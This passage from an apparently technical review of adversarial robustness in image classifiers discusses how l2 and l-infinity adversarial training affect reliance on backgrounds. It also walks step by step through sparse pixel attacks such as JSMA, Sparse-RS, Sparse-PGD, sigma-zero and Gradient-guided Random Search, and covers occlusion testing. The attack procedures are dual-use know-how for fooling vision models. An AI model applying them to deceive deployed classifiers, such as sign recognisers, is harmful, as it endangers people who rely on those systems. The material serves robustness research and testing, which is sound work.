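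RFS fell as the budget grew under both norms, but RCS fell only under l2 training. Clean accuracy probably doesn't explain this difference, because the l2 and l-infinity networks have similar clean accuracies at matching budget steps. At the largest budgets, for example, the ResNet-50s have 56.1% (l2) and 54.5% (l-infinity). The ordinary ResNet-50 has 75.8%, so comparisons with ordinary training are less secure than the finding that l2 training favours the background more than l-infinity training does.

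The study also used tests without noise. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version the new background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other from an image of a random class. Both versions contain the same artificial edges around the object, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of breaking the link between object and background. The relative drop in accuracy was 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 5.

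Waterbirds, the other data set of pasted images, contains land birds and water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The researchers trained a new final layer for each network on the training images and measured how much accuracy the network lost when the background didn't match the bird.

| Test | l2-trained networks with a larger gap than ordinary ones | l-infinity-trained networks with a larger gap |
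|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, gap in percentage points | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, gap in percentage points | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The l2 result is consistent, while the l-infinity result is close to chance. In both tests, though, the gaps tended to grow with the budget. A robust network also has less accuracy to lose, which tends to shrink its gap in percentage points and could hide some increases.

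Results on ordinary photographs were similar. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects in their own homes, in unusual positions and from unusual angles. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on these photographs than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to the whole image, all networks kept about the same share. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi attribute the difference to backgrounds, since corrupting the whole image preserves the link between object and background. But ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so it is weaker evidence than the pasted images.

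### How an attacker makes the background useful

To explain these results, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi analysed a linear model that predicts a number y from features x. The object features determine y, apart from a little noise, while the background features are only correlated with the object features. Ordinary training on enough data gives the background features no weight, but adversarial training can give them some.

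Let r = y − θ·x be the model's error on a clean example, where θ is the list of weights. An attacker who adds δ to the features changes the error to r − θ·δ. Within a budget of ε, the attacker can make θ·δ at most

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\theta\cdot\delta=\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The norm on the right is called the dual of the attacker's norm. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute weights, which is why the damage to the hundred-feature classifier earlier was epsilon times that sum. The dual of l2 is l2 itself, and the dual of l1 is the largest absolute weight. The attacker picks the sign of δ that makes the error worse, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)². If the features and the noise follow bell curves, r does too, with some standard deviation σ_θ, and the average of |r| is √(2/π) σ_θ. The adversarial loss is therefore

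$$L=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The σ_θ² term is the ordinary loss. The other two penalise large weights, and the penalty grows with the budget.

Suppose there is one object feature and one background feature, and the background feature is a perfect copy of the object feature. A weight of 1 on the object gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each, so the ordinary loss can't tell them apart. The penalty can:

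| Attacker's norm | Norm in the penalty | Weight on object only | Weight split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| l2 | l2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| l-infinity | sum of weights | 1 | 1 |

An l2 attacker has to divide its budget between the split model's two features and does 29% less damage, so adversarial training favors the split model. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by the full epsilon, so splitting gives no extra protection. If the background is an imperfect copy, using it also raises σ_θ, and training stops increasing the model's use of the background at the point where the extra error would outweigh the protection.

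The l-infinity case changes if the background feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large as the object's, a weight of 1/3 gives the same predictions and cuts the penalty to a third. An epsilon that badly distorts the object feature then hardly affects the background feature.

Simulations with two object features and three background features behaved as this argument predicts. Under l1 and l2 training, the share of squared weight on the background features rose with the budget. Under l-infinity training, it rose only after the researchers scaled up the background features. When they changed the correlations at random, models that used all the features degraded more than models restricted to the object features.

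To test the same idea with images, researchers trained ordinary ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 after tinting most images in half the classes red and most in the other half green. They made each tint by raising one colour channel by 0.25, and a perturbation of 8/255 is much too small to remove it. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate on similarly tinted test images, and this advantage was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A misleading cue can therefore raise robust accuracy, as long as it stays linked to the class in the test images.

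The scale of the background might also explain why RFS fell under l-infinity training while RCS did not. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi conjecture that typical backgrounds differ greatly between ten very different classes, while with a thousand classes a small change is enough to make one class's background resemble another's. They did not measure these scales. The model also assumes that object and background features are separate, which suits a bird on water better than a colour shared by both. It can explain why l-infinity training might ignore the background, but not why some of the Wide ResNets in their appendix used the background less after l-infinity training than after ordinary training.

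### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study a classifier instead of a model that predicts a number, and they use smaller perturbation budgets. Each feature consists of a signal that points towards a label with a certain strength, plus Gaussian noise. The object signal always points to the correct label, while the background signal does so in only a share ζ of the training images. They train one classifier on clean data, perturb the data against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two on test data where the background signal points to the correct label half the time.

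The effect on reliance on the background depends on ζ and on whether the object or the background separates the classes better. When ζ is high and the background separates them better, both l2 and l-infinity perturbations increase this reliance. But l-infinity perturbations reduce it when ζ is moderate, or when ζ is high and the object separates the classes better.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the object and the background both have a strength of 1, and the background is right for 75% of the images. The background's average pull towards the correct label is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for the object. An l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 reduces each pull by 0.1, which is 10% of the object's and 20% of the background's, so the object becomes relatively more useful. If the background instead has a strength of 2 and is right for 95% of the images, its pull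 is 1.8 and it loses only about 6%, so the background becomes relatively more useful. An l2 attacker puts more of the change on the feature with the larger weight, which tends to cancel the object's advantage in the first case.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, including some with a new perturbation at every training step, as in real adversarial training. They used only synthetic data with two features, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are.

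*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used real photographs to compare 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. One of these, object focus, measures how well a model's accuracy holds up when the background comes from another class. Across 11 pairs of matched models, object focus averaged 0.94 after ordinary training and 0.93 after adversarial training, a difference that was not statistically significant. The adversarial training had worked, since robustness to PGD and the fast gradient sign method rose from 0.12 to 0.52 in the same comparison.

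This weakens any general claim that adversarial training makes networks rely on backgrounds, but an average over 11 pairs could hide an increase in some of them. It also doesn't contradict the finding for large l2 budgets, because the average doesn't separate the norms. Training data may matter more than the training method. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position, cites earlier work in which a network's reliance on misleading cues depended more on its data.

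Evidence conflicts on whether l-infinity training, which produced the leaderboard networks described earlier, makes networks rely more or less on the background. Testers should therefore measure background reliance for each network rather than infer it from the training method.

### Noise on what the model itself uses

The core region is the part people consider important, so a network that relies on the background may lose relatively little accuracy when noise is added to the object. Singla and colleagues' figures show this for the ResNet-50 with an l2 epsilon of 3. With noise on the core, it lost 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 38% for the ordinary network. Someone who tested only this kind of noise might conclude that the robust network was better protected in general, when part of its advantage could come from using other regions.

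Conversely, a high RCS doesn't make a network robust to noise on the object. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to ignore the non-core region by adding noise to it in randomly chosen batches and penalising large gradients there. Average RCS rose from 0.62 to 0.76, and accuracy with noise outside the core rose from 52% to 64%. With noise on the core, accuracy did not improve. It fell from 12% to 9%, which is within the variation between training runs.

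Noise on the pixels that the model itself uses could have the opposite effect, particularly after l-infinity training. This training penalises the sum of absolute weights, which favours a few large weights over many small ones, consistent with the sparse gradient maps described earlier. Suppose two linear classifiers have the same margin and an l2 weight norm of 1, but one spreads its weight evenly over ten features and the other uses only two. Noise on all ten features, like whole-image noise, shifts both classifiers' totals by the same typical amount, σ, so it wouldn't reveal the difference. Noise on each classifier's two most important features shifts the first total by only 0.45σ and the second by σ.

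Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, found that a few features dominate the predictions of l-infinity-trained deep networks. They attacked those features by adding noise or covering them, and both attacks easily fooled the networks. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes a training method that spreads importance more evenly over the image and made l-infinity-trained networks more robust to these attacks. This suggests that relying on a few features contributes to the weakness, although the new method may have protected the networks in some other way.

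A tester can check whether a network depends on a few places, and whether those places lie on the object, by adding noise of the same total size to four masks of equal area: one inside the core region, one in the background, one on the model's highest-ranked pixels and one on random pixels. If noise on the highest-ranked pixels does much more damage than noise on random pixels, the network depends heavily on a few places. If it also does much more damage than noise inside the core region, some of those places probably lie outside the core region, or in a small part of it.

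A Grad-CAM ranking for the third mask could easily miss a dependence on the background. On RIVAL10, Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object about equally well for most networks, even though the networks' RFS differed widely. Ranking patches by the accuracy lost when noise covers them takes many more forward passes but measures the relevant effect directly. MoXI's order, which comes from removing patches, worked well for noise on ordinary networks. The tester should choose the mask with one set of noise draws and measure accuracy with another, because a few unlucky draws can otherwise make an unimportant patch look important.

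## Changing a few chosen pixels

A sparse attack gives the attacker more freedom than a grey square or a burst of noise does, because the attacker may change up to k pixels anywhere in the image to any colour. In tests on CIFAR-10, k is often 20, or about 2% of the image's 1,024 pixels. Adversarially trained networks withstand five or ten such changes far better than ordinary networks do, but most still misclassify nearly every image when 20 pixels are changed.

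### The saliency-map attack

The idea of attacking the most influential pixels goes back to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which appeared at a conference in 2016. Their attack, known as JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack), pushes an image towards a chosen wrong label t. It computes the gradient of every class's output F with respect to every pixel value and gives each value the score

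$$S_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A value scores highly if raising it increases the output for the target class and lowers the combined output for the others. Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a gradient of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel alone scores zero. Together they have gradients of 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair scores about 26.6. (This only works with raw scores. Probabilities add up to 1, so the two gradients would always be equal and opposite.)

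The attack turns the best pair of pixels fully white, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the predicted label becomes t. Another version reverses the selection rule and darkens pixels instead. On a small network that classifies MNIST digits, Papernot and colleagues reached the chosen label in 97.1% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32 pixels.

The method did much worse on photographs. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to ImageNet and let it change 50 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 then misclassified only 39.6% of images, including those it had got wrong before the attack. Replacing the exact gradients with rough estimates raised the figure to 44.8%. The exact gradients may have led the attack to the wrong pixels.

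### Why the search is hard

An attacker can choose 20 pixels from 1,024 in about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways, not counting the choice of colours. Ranking the pixels one at a time avoids searching through all of these but can miss combinations, as with the cat's two ears.

PGD avoids trying every possibility by moving gradually through the permitted box, but the images that a sparse attack permits don't form a box. If two images each have 20 changed pixels, with none in common, the image halfway between them has 40, which breaks a limit of 20. A version of PGD called PGD₀ therefore takes a step on the whole image and then restores all but k pixels to their original values. The change that remains may differ greatly from the original gradient step.

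The changes are also too large for the gradient to predict. Suppose that brightening a black pixel by v changes the margin by −0.4v + 0.6v². The gradient at v = 0 is −0.4, which suggests that turning the pixel white (v = 1) would lower the margin by 0.4. In fact it raises the margin by 0.2. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on this error. If g is the gradient at a pixel with C colour channels, and λ limits how fast the gradient changes over the pixel's range, then

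$$\big|\Delta\text{margin}-g\cdot v\big|\le \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

The black pixel has one channel and a λ of 1.2, so its error of 0.6 is as large as the bound allows.

The same paper measured how well gradients predicted the effect of changing one more pixel partway through an attack. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On one adversarially trained ResNet-50, the gradient predicted that changing any of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.053.

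### Random search

Sparse-RS, the attack that Croce and colleagues proposed, uses no gradients at all. The attacker needs only the network's scores.

1. Choose k pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random, which gives eight possible colours.
2. Restore some of these pixels and change the same number of new ones, again with random colours.
3. Run the network. Keep the swap if the margin falls, and undo it otherwise.
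4. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the attack has used 10,000 queries. Swap many pixels at a time at first and fewer later on.

Keeping only the improvements makes the enormous search manageable. Suppose that γ of the image's N pixels are helpful to the attacker, and that the label changes once r of them are among the k changed pixels. If the attack already has j helpful pixels, a random swap of one pixel removes an unhelpful one with probability (k − j)/k and adds a helpful one with probability (γ − j)/(N − k). Starting with none, the expected number of swaps is therefore

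$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\frac{k\,(N-k)}{(k-j)(\gamma-j)}$$

Croce and colleagues proved the case r = k for linear classifiers, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the general version. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack can change at most 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. The sum is then about 300. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every move, each attempt has at most a one in 70 million chance of succeeding.

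In the ImageNet test with 50 changed pixels, about 0.1% of the image, random search raised the ordinary ResNet-50's error to 95.8%. PGD₀, which had full access to the gradients, raised it to only 81.2%. Against an ordinary VGG network with 150 changed pixels, random search succeeded on every image, with a median of 25 queries.

### Gradient search over a mask

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) makes gradients more useful by separating the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel and m is the mask. The mask can't change gradually, so each pixel has a continuous score, and the mask selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

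1. Start with random colour changes and random scores.
2. Apply the colour changes at the k highest-scoring pixels and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move the colour changes by a fixed step in the harmful direction, as in ordinary PGD.
4. Move the scores in the direction that should raise the loss, treating the mask as a smooth function of the scores, and rebuild the mask.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three rounds, draw new random scores. Repeat from step 2.

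In one version of the attack, step 3 updates only the pixels in the mask. In another, it also updates the other pixels, so that a pixel already has a harmful colour when it enters the mask.

PGD₀ without restarts, allowed to change 20 pixels, reduced the accuracy of a network trained with l1 perturbations to 49.4%. Separating the mask from the colours weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and redrawing them when the mask got stuck lowered it to 18.1%.

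Random search and gradient search often fail on different images, so Zhong and Liu combined them into sparse-AutoAttack. It works like AutoAttack but runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 rounds each.

### Counting the changes needed

These attacks fix the number of pixels in advance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead look for the smallest number of changed values that fools the network. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, and a count gives no useful gradient because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes. They replace it with

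$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09, so the sum is close to a true count but varies smoothly. The attack minimises this sum, divided by d, plus a loss that is zero when the network's label is wrong and at least 1 when it is right. Gradient steps mainly reduce the margin while the network still gives the correct label, then reduce the count once the label changes.

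After every step, the attack resets all changes below a threshold to zero, because many tiny changes would otherwise remain. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises whenever the current image fools the network, and falls whenever it doesn't. The attack keeps the successful image with the fewest changes.

With 1,000 rounds per image, the median number of changed values was 11 for a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity perturbations, 15 for one trained against l2, and 20 and 32 for two trained against l1. Each value is a single colour value, so one pixel can account for three of them.

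On ImageNet, the median number of changes needed for misclassification was 5 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 3 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The lower median does not show that the robust network is more fragile, because Cinà and colleagues count images that a network already misclassifies as needing no changes. The robust network gets more than a third of clean images wrong, so three changes were enough for only about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly. With 24 changed values, its accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 17.4% for the ordinary network.

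### Twenty pixels on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu ran sparse-AutoAttack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The second column of the table lists the lead researcher behind each adversarially trained network. The last column is calculated from clean accuracy and accuracy at 20 pixels.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels changed | 20 pixels changed | Attack success rate, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
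| ordinary | ResNet-18 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | Gowal | 87.4% | 23.2% | 5.3% | 94% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | Sehwag | 84.6% | 25.0% | 6.7% | 92% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | Cui | 92.2% | 23.7% | 6.1% | 93% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | Z. Wang | 92.4% | 22.6% | 5.9% | 94% |
| l2, 0.5 | Rade | 90.6% | 34.5% | 7.2% | 92% |
| l2, 0.5 | Sehwag | 89.8% | 30.6% | 4.9% | 95% |
| l2, 0.5 | Z. Wang | 95.2% | 43.1% | 10.2% | 89% |
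| l2, 0.5 | Rebuffi | 91.8% | 43.8% | 14.1% | 85% |
| l1, 12 | Croce | 80.7% | 45.9% | 16.9% | 79% |
| l1, 12 | Jiang | 76.2% | 43.2% | 16.8% | 78% |

Adversarial training helps when the attacker can change only a few pixels. At ten pixels, the ordinary network is almost always wrong, while the adversarially trained networks keep 23% to 46% accuracy. The difference is larger at five pixels, where *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that sparse-AutoAttack left 5.7% accuracy for an ordinary network, 44.3% for Gowal's and 59.7% for Sehwag's l2 network. At 20 pixels, little of this protection remains.

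The size of the changes relative to each training budget roughly matches the order of the groups. Setting 20 mid-grey pixels to extreme colours moves 60 values by 0.5 each. That is 16 times the l-infinity budget, nearly 8 times the l2 budget (0.5 × √60 ≈ 3.9, against 0.5) and 2.5 times the l1 budget (30 against 12). Zhong and Liu note that attacks within an l1 budget tend to be fairly sparse, so l1 training includes similar perturbations. However, the l1 networks have the lowest clean accuracy. The best l2 network comes close to them at 20 pixels and is 11 points more accurate on clean images.

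### Networks trained on sparse attacks

A network can learn to resist these changes if the training attack is good enough. Zhong and Liu trained networks on perturbations from 20 rounds of Sparse-PGD, letting the attack change more pixels in training than in testing. They used both standard adversarial training and TRADES, and compared the results with networks trained on PGD₀.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD₀, 20 pixels | Sparse-PGD, stronger version | sparse-AutoAttack |
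|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀, standard | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀, TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, standard | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, TRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Under attack, the network in the last row is about nine times as accurate as Sehwag's l-infinity network and more than ten times as accurate as the other l-infinity networks. Its clean accuracy is only about four points below the ordinary network's. Sparse-PGD training also helps on larger images. On a hundred-class version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy with 200 changed pixels from 0.0% to 61.2%.

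Some of the apparent robustness is false. The first network in the table keeps 56.0% accuracy under the attack it trained on, but only 2.4% under the full set of attacks. Networks trained on Sparse-PGD have a milder form of the same problem, since random search finds many failures that the gradient attack misses. On these networks, the gradient's predictions are negatively correlated with the true effect of changing a pixel, so following the gradient is worse than guessing. Testers should always include an attack that works without gradients and never rely on the one used in training.

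The resistance extends only partly to changes to a block of adjacent pixels. When the attacker could rewrite a single 5 by 5 square, the TRADES network's accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary network.

### A search that uses the gradient cautiously

The newest attack, Gradient-guided Random Search from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines the two approaches in a single run. It makes random swaps, as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try.

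1. Start with k random pixels and random colours. Run the network and compute the gradient.
2. For every unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how far the best extreme colour would lower the margin. For every changed pixel, predict how much it currently contributes to the attack.
3. Draw pixels to add, favouring large predicted gains, and pixels to restore, favouring small contributions. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of its gradient indicate.
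4. Run the network and keep the swap only if the true margin falls. Until the attack accepts a swap, don't propose the same pixel again unless too few others remain.

Step 3 draws each pixel with a weight of exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations its score is above average. T is 4 for additions, so a pixel four standard deviations above average is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For restorations T is 1, which makes such a pixel 55 times as likely. T is higher for additions because their predicted effects are so unreliable. On the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.06 to 0.12 for additions and 0.63 to 0.65 for restorations.

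The rule for accepting swaps matters most. When the researchers let the attack accept every swap, as Sparse-PGD does, the accuracy of Gowal's network under attack rose from 4.6% to 26.1%.

They tested the attack on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, changing 20 pixels per image and using 1,000 or 2,000 images per network. Eight are the l-infinity and l2 networks in the table above, and the ninth is a transformer called XCiT.

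| Attack | Lowest accuracy left | Highest | Average over nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 48.2% | 69.4% | 56.3% |
| sigma-zero | 18.8% | 37.1% | 27.2% |
| PGD₀ | 15.1% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 5.8% | 18.2% | 11.2% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 4.7% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Gradient-guided Random Search | 3.1% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| the last two combined | 2.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Accuracy under GreedyPixel alone, which ranks the pixels once using the gradient at the clean image, is about ten times the accuracy under the combined attacks. Under PGD₀ alone, it is more than four times as high. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sigma-zero, which minimises the number of changed values instead of changed pixels. It counts changing one value in each of 21 pixels as a smaller change than changing all three values in ten pixels, even though the first breaks a 20-pixel limit.

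Sparse-AutoAttack was stronger than the new attack on Sehwag's l2 network, leaving 4.7% accuracy compared with 6.4%, so running both gives a safer estimate of robustness. The new attack left 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy on the two networks trained with Sparse-PGD, which remain far more robust than the other nine.

The ImageNet results use 1,000 photographs, in which 20, 50 and 100 pixels make up 0.04%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the image.

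| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, robust (Salman) | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Salman) | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Wong) | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT, robust | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

The robust ResNet-50s have lower clean accuracy, about 64% for Salman's and 54% for Wong's, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary one. With 20 pixels changed, both kept roughly 32% of their clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept about 22%. Adversarial training therefore gives a small advantage here. Gupta and colleagues' painted strokes, which cover many more pixels, fooled robust ResNet-50s sooner than an ordinary one, so the advantage may not extend beyond a few scattered pixels. XCiT did much better than the ResNets, but without results for an ordinarily trained XCiT, it's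 unclear how much of this comes from its design.

A weak attack can reverse the ranking of networks. At 50 pixels, PGD₀ left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 48.2% accuracy and the three robust ResNets with 26.7% to 36.6%. Under the stronger attack, the ordinary network had the lowest accuracy. PGD₀'s results also depend heavily on its settings, since it left an ordinary ResNet-50 with only 18.8% accuracy in the earlier test by Croce and colleagues.

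### An attack guided by SHAP values

Explanation methods can also choose which pixels to change. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, used SHAP values, which are practical approximations of Shapley values. If φ is the SHAP value of a colour value x, and |φ| is at least a threshold v, the attack changes x to

$$x'=\begin{cases}x-\varepsilon|\varphi| & \text{if } x\ge 1-h\\ x+\varepsilon|\varphi| & \text{if } x\le h\end{cases}$$

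All other values stay the same, so the attack changes only values that are both influential and very dark or very bright, and moves them towards the middle of the range. The recommended starting points are v = 2σ, h = 0.2 to 0.3 and ε = 1/(20σ), where σ is the standard deviation of φ. With these settings, a value whose influence is exactly at the threshold v moves by 0.1, and one twice as influential moves by 0.2. There is no fixed limit on the number of pixels changed.

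Mollard and colleagues' explanation doesn't quite match their formula. They argue that an attacker should neutralise the pixels that support the class and push those that oppose it towards black or white. The formula uses the absolute value of φ, so it moves both kinds towards the middle.

They compared the attack with the fast gradient sign method, choosing strengths at which the changes looked similarly faint.

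| Images | Clean accuracy | Misclassified, gradient sign | Misclassified, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal faces | 99.5% | 52% | 73% |
| cats and dogs | 98% | 98% | 89% |
| MNIST digits | 99% | 34% | 60% |
| men's and women's faces | 97% | 69% | 98% |

Three of the test networks were small convolutional models with 76,000 to 450,000 parameters. The fourth, which classified cats and dogs, was the much larger EfficientNetB7. Mollard and colleagues do not describe any of them as adversarially trained, so the results don't show how well the attack works against such networks.

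The gradient attack was also a weak baseline. It used an epsilon of 0.2 on the three small networks, more than six times the usual 8/255, but still failed on 31% to 66% of images. Mollard and colleagues attribute this to uninformative gradients, a problem that random search avoids without SHAP values. A tester could check whether SHAP values add anything by using them to choose 20 pixels on one of the RobustBench networks, then comparing the remaining accuracy with the 3% to 12% under Gradient-guided Random Search.

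## Checking whether an accuracy drop shows a weakness

If a sticker hides the number on a speed-limit sign, no driver can read the limit, so a classifier's error on that sign doesn't show a particular weakness. Attacks on important features target this kind of evidence, so a tester has to work out why accuracy fell. The mask may have hidden information that any observer would need. The fill may look so unlike the training images that it causes errors wherever it appears. Or enough evidence may remain visible, and the network fails because it relied too heavily on the hidden part.

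Researchers who evaluate attribution maps treat errors caused by the fill itself as a nuisance. For robustness testing, these errors are real failures, because stickers and dirt on a lens are also unlike the training images. But a network that fails wherever a grey square appears has a different weakness from one that fails only when the square covers a cat's ears.

### Random masks of the same area and shape

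A random mask of equal area shows how much damage comes from covering any part of the image, important or not. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs in three different orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. An ordinary ResNet-50 soon changed its labels in all three cases. With half of each image blacked out at random, it often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 (l2, epsilon 3) gave similar results. A tester who had covered only the most salient patches might have attributed all the damage to the loss of those patches.

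The random mask also has to match the shape of the attack's mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) erased random parts of bird photographs and trained new networks on the results. Accuracy was 71.0% when half of each image was erased as scattered pixels, but 28.2% when half was erased as a single rectangle. Erasing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information. An attack that erases one rectangle would therefore seem to target important features when compared with scattered random pixels, even if it had placed the rectangle at random.

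For irregular masks, Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, use the mask from another image and shift it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. They shift it because ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre, so an unshifted mask could still cover the object. The shifted mask keeps its original area and texture but is unrelated to the new image.

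They use it to split the accuracy loss F into lost information and artefacts of the fill. Let U be the loss when the least important pixels go first, and let F′ and U′ be the two losses with borrowed masks. The artefacts then account for at most about

$$\delta = U + F' - U'$$

Removing unimportant pixels loses little information, so U is mostly artefact. Adding F′ − U′ corrects for the different textures of the two masks, which gives δ = U + (F′ − U′). If F is 30 points, U is 5, F′ is 12 and U′ is 9, then δ is 8, and lost information explains 22 to 30 points of F. The method assumes that artefacts don't depend on the image, so it doesn't suit attacks that optimise the content of the mask.

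Even if masking the chosen region lowers accuracy much more than masking a random one, this shows only that the chosen region mattered to the network. People might also need to see that region to recognize the object, so the larger drop doesn't by itself show a weakness.

### Several fills

Repeating the test with other fills separates the effect of hiding a region from the effect of the fill itself. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) covered objects from 23 classes with five kinds of content. The table gives accuracy with more than half of the object covered. ViT, DeiT and Swin are vision transformers.

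| Network | No occlusion | White | Black | Noise | Zebra stripes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 31.7% | 25.8% | 36.6% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 72.2% | 78.5% | 77.1% | 76.2% | 69.8% |

DeiT looks about as robust as Swin when white, black or noise covers part of the image, but its accuracy is 40 points lower than Swin's when zebra stripes cover it. DeiT can evidently recognise many half-hidden objects, so its failure under stripes comes mainly from the stripe pattern rather than from the loss of what the stripes hide.

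Kassaw and colleagues concluded that artificial occlusions rank networks much as real ones do, because a statistical test ruled out random rankings. That result is only weak evidence that the rankings closely match. With real occluders hiding more than half of the object, ViT scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 (47.7% versus 46.8%), but it scored lower than ResNet-50 with every artificial fill.

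Any fill used to cover part of an image can itself affect the result. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, a 2017 paper on optimised masks, warns that constant colours and noise trigger artefacts more easily than blur does because of their sharp contrasts. Blur, however, can leave evidence behind. Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify the class of some fully blurred photographs, and Brocki and Chung chose a blur that reduced a network's accuracy to zero when applied to the whole image. A tester should try at least one solid colour, one texture and one strong blur, and report the results separately. If accuracy falls about equally under all of them, the loss of the hidden content is a more likely cause than the fill.

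### People on the same images

Human accuracy on masked images helps check whether enough evidence remains to identify the object. If people can still name it, the mask hasn't hidden everything that matters. If they can't, there may still be enough evidence for a network, which may be able to use textures or backgrounds that people overlook.

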